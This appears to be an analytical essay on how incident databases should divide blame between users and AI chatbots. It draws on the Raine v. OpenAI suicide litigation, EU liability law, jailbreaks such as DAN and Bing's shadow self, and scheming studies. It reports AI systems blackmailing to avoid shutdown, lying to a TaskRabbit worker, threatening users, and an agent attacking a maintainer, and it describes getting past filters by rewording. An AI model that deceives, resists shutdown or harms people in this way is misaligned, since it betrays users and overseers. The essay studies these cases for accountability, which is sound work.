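| The user | Something the user did without fault | Not reduced |
| A bystander | Something the user did | Not reduced, though national law may let the maker recover money from the user |

These rules matter only if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind the directive covers, such as death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm. Most people insulted by a chatbot would therefore have no claim. According to the European Parliament's summary, the court presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. A threat in reply to a homework question looks like such a malfunction, but threats from a chatbot playing a tyrant at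 the user's request do not.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but does not decide who pays for damage. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". A use can meet this definition even if the user has bad intentions. Companies that provide high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse in advance.

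The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, such as a death. The system need not be the main cause, and nobody need be at fault. An event would therefore still count if the user provoked the system, provided that the system contributed to the harm. This is close to the AI Incident Database's test of whether a system is implicated, and neither test measures the user's share in the harm.

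### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, presents one side's selection from a very long chat history, and no court has yet tested it at trial.

According to the complaint, Adam began by asking ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. The complaint quotes no hostile replies. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that the chatbot was too warm, encouraged his darkest thoughts and drew him away from his family. They attribute this to design choices, such as a memory for personal details and a manner that imitated human empathy. They also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm with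 an instruction to stay in the conversation. If they are right, ChatGPT's role as confidant resulted more from how OpenAI had shaped the assistant persona than from persona drift.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT was also the first to suggest that Adam might be asking for a piece of writing, though the same reply allowed for personal reasons. Adam then adopted the writing explanation, and ChatGPT continued to engage with the subject as fiction. This order matters for attribution because DAN's users wrote the fiction themselves, whereas ChatGPT allegedly offered it to a user who had already disclosed that he was at risk.

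More charitably, that offer may have been an attempt to learn the user's purpose and treat him properly, since novelists do ask about suicide. But the answer is useful only if the system checks it against the other information it has. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory held Adam's age and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied ChatGPT had caused the death and said it had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI added that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it, and the complaint quotes him saying much the same. An earlier risk of suicide makes it harder to know whether he would have died without ChatGPT, but it does not show that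 ChatGPT made no difference.

As a fallback, the company also argued in its filing that if anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. Calling the use "unforeseeable" invokes the rule on foreseeable misuse and could defeat the claim. The phrase "in part" leaves room for comparative fault, under which Adam's share of the fault could reduce what his parents receive for his death, even though they brought the case.

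OpenAI cited its terms of use to support the charge of misuse. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the terms require users to follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that, according to the company, Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings.

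The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), he said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson was denying that Adam misused the product. If OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep talking to people in distress, Adam was using it normally when he was in distress and kept talking to it.

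OpenAI's terms are weak evidence that the use was "unforeseeable", because a company that prohibits a use has already thought of it. OpenAI had also written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to users who raised the subject. The terms might still help OpenAI argue that Adam was partly at fault, though a jury may doubt that a suicidal teenager could weigh a usage policy.

OpenAI's argument about disguised intentions is better. A user who misleads a safeguard deprives it of information it needs, which makes a mistake more likely, as when a patient lies to a pharmacist. The argument would be strongest if the full history showed ChatGPT steering Adam firmly towards help until he deceived it, and much weaker if ChatGPT had suggested the false explanation and had plenty of evidence against it.

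Both sides cite totals from the same chat history. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, but ChatGPT's total could include messages urging him to call a crisis line. Neither side's totals establish how he would have acted if ChatGPT had replied differently.

### Where the litigation stands

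The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated Raine with 11 other cases on 3 February 2026, which OpenAI had supported and Adam's parents had opposed. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. In August, that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as reported in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

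The court has apparently not yet ruled on Adam's own fault. A more basic question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside strict product liability, the rule that makes a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it was careful. The families' negligence claims could continue either way. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the court in Garcia v. Character Technologies treated a chatbot as a product. Pliauskaite (2024) explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that the EU directive covers stand-alone software, including software as a service and AI systems, so it largely avoids this dispute.

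One of the newer suits alleges that the user did much less to elicit the chatbot's persona. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, had mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. The San Francisco Focal reports that, according to the suit, ChatGPT then acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas about existence that Mathias had not asked for. If the transcripts support this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame him for the chatbot's character, although his later messages also shaped the conversation.

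In other suits, the user's fault hardly matters. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging mainly that it had called its products safe without basis. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints also describe some safeguards as easy to circumvent. A user's success in getting around a safeguard is evidence for the states' case, although the same conduct might reduce that user's award in a private suit.

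### What an incident coder can borrow

Incident coders can also use foreseeability, with some care. Allmendinger and colleagues require them to leave the judgement to courts, but they can still record facts that bear on it, such as earlier complaints, the maker's policies and previous attempts to fix the problem. Deepa Gupta's complaint in November 2022, for example, made the later quarrels with Bing more foreseeable.

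A rare use can also be foreseeable. The petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's order cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If only one user in 100,000 did something each week, that would still be about 7,000 people. Foreseeability therefore helps identify what the developer should have prepared for, but it does not measure how much the user's words raised the probability of the reply. For example, the tenth DAN prompt was more foreseeable than the first, but it was no less a cause of the reply.

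Databases could also follow the law in distinguishing who suffered the harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that a federal suit brought for his estate should wait for a similar case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging harm to others was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm.

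Soelberg's messages might reduce an award for his own death, but they were not his mother's fault. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, was also not at fault for his messages. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Scott Shambaugh, the target of the Matplotlib agent, had elicited nothing as a user either. Incident records that name the injured person separately from the person who typed the prompts would distinguish these cases from Raine.

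The percentages should not carry over to incident coding. Shares of fault must add up to 100 because a court is dividing one sum of money, but the causal ratings in Carro and Lagnado's study had no such limit. Scaling the ratings for the ordered hacking to total 100 would give the user about 57 and the AI 43, and would hide the participants' judgement that both contributed heavily.

Some legal rules also exclude causes by design. Under the EU directive, the maker's liability to a bystander stays the same however much the user contributed, because the rule is meant to protect the injured person. A coder who followed that rule would leave the user's contribution out of the record. A breach of the terms of use also does not in itself make a reply more likely, because the model responds only to the text it receives.

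A settlement would provide even less guidance, since companies sometimes pay to avoid a trial and families sometimes accept less than they could have won. The evidence from a lawsuit is more useful to a coder than the amount paid. According to the petition in the ChatGPT cases, the parties are expected to exchange terabytes of stored data, which could include the complete conversations and system settings that press reports almost never contain.

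## How far a user's provocation should lower attribution to the system

An incident coder must decide how far a user's provocation lowers the attribution to the system. One view is that it should lower it a lot, because the user wrote the scene. Another is that it shouldn't lower it at all, because the system is supposed to keep to the assistant persona under pressure. A third approach makes the reduction depend on what the user asked for.

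Much of the published argument is about laboratory tests rather than incidents. Researchers who deliberately provoke models face the same complaint as DAN's users, that they wrote the bad behaviour themselves.

### The case for a large discount

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes that complaint most fully. It deals mainly with tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its makers do not want, and compares these tests with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who worked with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

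Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers do something similar. In one Anthropic study, models read emails revealing that a man who planned to shut them down was having an affair, and some threatened to expose him. The scenario closed off other ways for the models to reach their goal. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but it gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

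By this reasoning, Roose was closer to one of Nim's trainers than to a bystander when he told Bing's chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor. An audience that sees an actor play a convincing gangster learns nothing about how the actor behaves at home. A DAN screenshot would likewise be poor evidence of how ChatGPT responds to a request for a recipe.

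GPT-4 became famous for trying to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs service, to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and for falsely telling the worker it was blind. Many retellings leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. An incident record that omits the user's messages leaves out the human's part in the same way.

Summerfield and colleagues do not discuss incident records, and they want better tests rather than less concern about AI. Others have used the argument more bluntly. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes David Sacks, then advising Donald Trump on AI, as saying that it is easy to steer a model towards a headline. Microsoft made much the same argument about the Copilot replies, and OpenAI made a legal version of it in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit.

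Aengus Lynch, the lead author of the blackmail study, agreed in comments to Transformer that his team had deliberately removed the harmless options one by one, but said the model could always have accepted being replaced. The same reasoning applies to chatbot incidents, since a chatbot asked to play a villain can still decline.

The comparison with an actor has another weakness. If a model has no character of its own and only plays parts, the helpful assistant is also a part, yet nobody discounts its good answers because a developer wrote the role. Users deal with whichever character appears, and the model has no separate "real" conduct behind it.

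The comparison with Nim's trainers also applies only if the user gave the system a cue. Roose gave one by raising the idea of a shadow self, but it is hard to see how a request to avoid emojis could have cued Copilot's contempt for the user who made it.

Less contrived tests also find failures. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios that human raters had judged realistic. The scenarios included conflicting instructions, simulated tools and pressure that built up over several turns. Even the best models had gaps in particular categories, and most had weaknesses across categories. These results are a better answer to the objection that such tests are unrealistic than to the objection that they provoke failures, because the scenarios still apply pressure on purpose. But models that did well in one category tended to do well in the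 others, which suggests that good conduct under pressure is partly a general property of the model.

### The case for no discount

McGregor's advice, which he drew from Roose's transcript, comes close to this position. He suggested treating a chatbot's output as intended by whoever moderates it, because he worried that society would otherwise hold the chatbot itself responsible, even though people had designed it.

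Developers have accepted some responsibility for keeping a model's character stable. In a document describing the character it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic says it cares about Claude's sense of self and psychological security partly because they may affect how Claude behaves. Although this is an aim for training and not a theory of attribution, a company that tries to give a model a stable character can hardly make users responsible for keeping it stable.

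The company also controls far more than the user, who can only type, because it chooses the training, the filters and the length of a session. And a weakness that one person finds by provoking a chatbot may also be triggered by someone else by accident.

Counting every threat from a requested villain fully against the system would harm fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a study of how well language models play villains, argues that safety training already limits their performance in stories that need deceit, selfishness or cruelty. Full attribution would make refusing to write villains the easiest way for a developer to improve its record. This would hurt novelists without making anyone safer from unrequested threats.

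A fictional villain's threat is usually harmless because the user asked for it. A rule that counts only harmful threats would therefore still let the user's request affect the record.

McGregor's argument is also about responsibility. Even if it is right, it doesn't settle what a coder should write under "cause". A coder can hold Microsoft responsible for everything its chatbot wrote to Roose and still record that he asked for some of it.

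### The case for a graded discount

José Orallo, who studies the evaluation of AI at Cambridge, takes a view close to the third position in his comments to Transformer. He objects to researchers who try one prompt, get a bad reply and present it as a discovery. He would rather know how likely the reply is, what makes it more likely, and by what mechanism. Coders usually can't determine these things from an incident record, but the record can preserve the conditions under which the reply appeared.

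Ordinary judgement also treats attribution as a matter of degree. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study lowered the AI's causal rating when the user had ordered the theft, but the rating stayed well above zero. It is hard to decide how much to lower attribution to the system, and a coder who subtracts the user's share from 100 will get it wrong.

### Why causal shares can add up to more than 100 per cent

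Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, point out that people think of a switch as the cause of a light going on because it is usually the last thing to change. The wiring and the bulb are just as necessary. In a chat, the user's message is like the switch because it comes immediately before the reply, while the model has been in place for months.

Medical researchers have a standard way to show that such causes overlap. In *On causal and preventive interdependence*, Pearce and Greenland (2023) imagine 1,000 people who smoke and have also worked with asbestos, 35 of whom develop lung cancer. Nine cases are due to smoking alone, four to asbestos alone, 21 to the two together, and one to neither.

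If none of these people had smoked, 30 of the 35 cases (86 per cent) would not have happened. Without asbestos, 25 (71 per cent) would not have happened. The manuscript gives the second figure as 61 per cent, which is an arithmetical error. The shares add up to 157 per cent because the 21 cases caused by smoking and asbestos together count towards both. Rothman and Greenland note that the total of such shares has no upper limit, since one case can have many causes.

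The persona experiment by Lu and colleagues allows a similar calculation. Let h₁ be the rate of harmful answers with a persona prompt and h₀ the rate for the questions alone. The share of the elicited harmful answers that would not have occurred without the prompt is

share = (h₁ − h₀) / h₁.

With h₁ between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent and h₀ between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent, the share is at least (65.3 − 4.5) / 65.3, or about 93 per cent, and at most (88.5 − 0.5) / 88.5, or about 99 per cent. Yet limiting the models' internal activity, with the prompts unchanged, removed nearly 60 per cent of the harmful answers, so the two shares add up to more than 150 per cent.

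At least about half of the harmful answers must therefore have depended on both the prompt and the model, because 93 + 60 − 100 = 53, and changing either would have prevented them. A coder who attributed 93 per cent to the user and the remaining 7 to the system would miss this overlap.

This illustrative calculation assumes that the prompt alone explains the difference between the two rates, and that a persona prompt never prevented a harmful answer that the bare question would have produced. If it sometimes did, the user's share would be higher. The rates for the three models are given as ranges, and the 60 per cent figure applies to only two of the models. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful and agreed with a human on 91.6 per cent of 200 samples, so labelling errors could change all the figures. The shares describe large sets of answers and cannot be applied to a single reply.

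The 60 per cent figure is also not a final measure of "the system's share". Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that such a figure has practical meaning only if someone can name the change that would bring about the reduction. Limiting the models' activity is one such change, and better training might remove more harmful answers. Removing the model altogether would remove all of them, but knowing that is not useful.

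The apparent importance of a cause also depends on what else varies. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl that develops yellow legs only when it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds several breeds the same yellow corn will think the colour is inherited. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will attribute it to diet.

The causes a chatbot experiment can identify also depend on what it varies. Soligo and colleagues sent the same rejections to different models, so the differences they found came from the models. Lu and colleagues varied the prompts given to each model and found that prompts had a large effect. Both findings are right, but neither experiment measured a fixed split of causation between users and systems.

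### A graded test

The test proposed here is new, and no incident database uses it. The coder applies it to each reply, or each run of similar replies, because a conversation can contain both requested and unrequested harm. The coder describes the user's part in words and rates the system separately, so a large contribution from the user is not subtracted from the system's.

Coders should first establish what the user asked for. A request weakens the evidence that the system would behave this way unprompted, as Summerfield and colleagues argue about laboratory tests. It does not excuse a failure to refuse, so a reply that is poor evidence of spontaneous hostility can still be good evidence of a weak safeguard.

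| Discount | When it applies | What the record still attributes to the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user neither asked for this type of content nor steered towards it, or had already asked the chatbot to stop | The content and the failure to prevent it |
| Small | The user steered towards the content without asking for it | Most of the content and the failure to prevent it |
| Partial | The user asked for it, the developer's rules prohibited it, and little effort was enough | The failure to refuse |
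| Large | The user asked for it, and either the rules allowed it or getting round them took great skill or persistence | Little more than the ability to produce it |

Any behavior that went beyond the user's request gets its own entry. When The Wall Street Journal's reporter asked for a boyfriend and got a demand for her credit card details, coders would reduce attribution separately for the flirting and the demand. An innocent message, such as a correction about the year, does not count as steering, even if the system's reply would not have occurred without it.

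Once a user tries to stop the behaviour, their earlier provocation no longer lowers attribution to the system for later replies of the same type. The coder has to check that the user meant it, because someone playing a victim may type "please stop" as part of the scene. The user's effort matters mostly when they are deliberately trying to elicit the behaviour. A prompt that anyone can paste still shows a failure to refuse, but an attack that takes an expert seven hours is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary user will encounter.

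The coder also records who was harmed and whether the maker could have expected the request. These facts don't change the discount for provocation, because they don't affect what caused the reply, but developers and courts need them for other decisions. Weak evidence should make the coder less confident in the discount, but should not change its size.

### The test applied to the cases

| Reply | What the user asked for | Effort, and attempts to stop it | Person at risk of harm | Main gap in the evidence | Discount |
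|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN swears in answer to a sum | An uninhibited character | A pasted prompt; none | Nobody obvious | How often it happened | Large |
| DAN endorses violence | Something that broke the rules | A pasted prompt; none | Possibly outsiders | How often it happened | Partial |
| Bing's shadow self wants to be free | An unfiltered shadow self | A few questions; none | Roose, slightly | Microsoft's actual instructions | Large |
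| Bing lists destructive acts | Examples of such acts | One rewording after a filter; none | Roose, slightly | The deleted replies | Partial |
| Bing first declares its love | A secret | Friendly questions; none yet | Roose | No reruns | Small |
| Bing keeps declaring its love | Other subjects | None; five failed attempts | Roose | No reruns | None |
| Bing puts its rules before von Hagen's safety | A choice between the two | One question; none | Von Hagen | No test with another name | Small |
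| Gemini tells a student to die | Quiz answers | None visible; no chance to | The student | Possible hidden instructions | None |
| Copilot threatens users as SupremacyAGI | A ruler whom all must worship | A pasted prompt; refusal to worship | Nobody obvious | Microsoft's rules on such fiction | Large or partial |
| Copilot abuses a user over emojis | No emojis | One request; the request itself | The user | Which users were sincere | None |
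| The Matplotlib agent attacks Shambaugh | Perhaps a combative manner, from the owner | A page of plain English; none before the attack | Shambaugh | Who wrote the file, and any order | Small, with odds |

The table has no column for whether the maker could have expected the user's request, because it would barely distinguish the cases. By the time of each incident, the maker had reason to expect some version of the request, whether role-play, a search for one's own name or a badly pasted quiz.

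The large discount for Bing's shadow self seems justified if the hidden instructions that McGregor lists are accurate, because the chatbot was then following Microsoft's rules as well as Roose's request. When a user created a pretext, "such as testing, acting", the chatbot was supposed to carry out the task with a short disclaimer, provided that the response was not harmful. Bing's reply about wanting to be free did open with a disclaimer. The case for a discount is weaker for the later list of destructive acts, because a filter had just removed something very similar.

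The emoji row covers the plain request. The Reddit user who wrote that a certain number of emojis would be fatal, however, had outlined a cruel joke. That is steering, so the coder would apply a small discount. In Fraser's case, the coder would apply no discount to the mockery that followed his opening request and a small one to the replies after he brought up the Joker. The coder can't classify his question about suicide without knowing when he asked it.

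Shambaugh's rejection of the agent's code is not in the "asked for" column because he neither asked for an attack nor steered the agent towards one. Any reduction in attribution to the system depends on what the agent's owner did.

### Recording uncertainty as odds

For some incidents, the right discount would be clear if the facts were known, but the facts are in doubt. Shambaugh's assessment of the attack on him is a good model for recording this doubt. He gave three explanations probabilities of 75, 20 and 5 per cent, and each explanation leads to a different discount.

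| Explanation | Odds | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without an order | 15 | Small if the owner wrote the combative lines, none if the agent did |
| The owner ordered or approved the attack | 4 | Partial if ordered, small if only approved |
| A person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand | 1 | Partial if a chatbot wrote it; otherwise not an AI incident |

The odds measure doubt about what happened, not how much of the attack the agent (75 per cent) and its owner (20 per cent) each caused. An analyst counting attacks that nobody ordered would add 0.75 for this incident instead of 1. Ten such records would give an expected total of 7.5, compared with 10 if each had a single label.

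Odds are only useful if they are published with the evidence, so that other people can revise them. The Shamblog lists evidence under each explanation. For example, the owner's statement has curly apostrophes and the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that the statement was written in a word processor. That helps to show that the agent did not write the statement, but it has no bearing on whether the owner ordered the attack. A commenter on the blog thought the attack differed too much from the agent's other posts and suspected that a person was role-playing through it. A coder who agreed would shift some probability from the first explanation to the second, and a database could publish both sets of odds.

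New evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | hidden instructions) / P(evidence | no hidden instructions).

Suppose a coder starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the student gave Gemini hidden instructions. Google then says that its model broke its policies and does not accuse the student. If the coder thinks this response is half as likely if there were hidden instructions as if there were none, the odds fall to 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. These numbers are invented, and another coder might think Google would have said the same thing either way, but the two coders could then trace their disagreement to how they interpret Google's response.

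### Would coders agree?

Coders would disagree fairly often about whether a company's rules allowed a reply. For SupremacyAGI, they would have to decide whether Microsoft's rules allowed an obviously fictional tyrant to threaten the user who had created it. Microsoft called the replies an exploit, which favours a partial discount for provocation. But it said so after the replies had embarrassed it, and a company can always describe its rules more strictly in hindsight.

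Steering is also hard to distinguish from ordinary conversation. Roose told the chatbot that he liked it and asked for a secret. Coders will disagree about whether he was inviting intimacy or making polite conversation.

Some of this disagreement is manageable. Coders should answer the factual questions first and then look up the discount, so that a feeling that the user deserved it cannot directly affect the coding. Because the four levels are ordered, a measure of agreement can treat a disagreement between "none" and "large" as worse than one between "none" and "small". If coders still could not agree, a database could drop the levels and keep two questions, whether the user asked for this type of content and whether the user tried to stop it. In the table above, the first question alone separates cases with large or partial discounts from those with small or no discounts.

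Automating this judgement would not remove the problem. The post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a project in which two automated detectors of bad behaviour were confidently wrong. One gave a dramatic false signal, and the other missed a model openly responding to a harmful situation. The researchers found the errors only when they read the transcripts. The judge that Lu and colleagues used did much better, but deciding whether an answer is harmful is easier than deciding whether the user asked for it in an earlier message.

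The test therefore needs a trial before any database adopts it. If trained coders with the full transcript cannot agree even on the two basic questions, the proposal fails. Disagreement over the finer levels would be less damaging. Coders already disagree over the codes for cause and intent, though publishing a single label hides this.

### Would companies exploit it?

A field labelled "user provoked" would help any company with an embarrassing chatbot deflect blame. If a database had copied Microsoft's description of the Copilot prompts into such a field, it would have lowered attribution to the system for the emoji replies as well as for the tyrant persona's threats.

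A loose definition of provocation would lead coders to attribute too much to users. Levine notes that the share of disease attributed to a risk factor grows as researchers define the factor more broadly. For example, counting everyone over 15 as exposed would attribute all breast cancer to age without explaining it. Similarly, if provocation included any message that made a reply more likely, coders would count nearly every incident as provoked.

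A user's provocation lowers attribution to the system only if the user requested the type of content that appeared, and coders apply no discount until someone produces the request. A company that wants a larger discount has to supply the relevant messages, with the user's consent where they are private, or let an independent investigator read them. Coders would record a general statement about misuse as the company's claim, without changing the discount. Even if a company's case for a discount succeeded, the system's failure to refuse would stay in the record, unless the rules allowed the content or the attack took unusual skill.

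Starting with no reduction for provocation can be unfair to the company, which may have logs proving that a user staged a threat but be unable to publish a private conversation. The record will then be unfair until an investigator sees the logs. Users also have reasons to hide a prompt, since a spontaneous threat gets more attention than a requested one. In the meantime, the coder can reflect such suspicions in the odds if they give a reason for them.

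Companies would also keep an advantage that no database field can remove, because they hold the logs and can choose which to release. A developer would release a transcript that showed a user asking for abuse and cite privacy to withhold one that did not. Databases could partly correct for this by recording who was asked for the logs and who refused. For the Gemini case, the entry would record that the student's chat is public and that Google has not explained what caused the reply.
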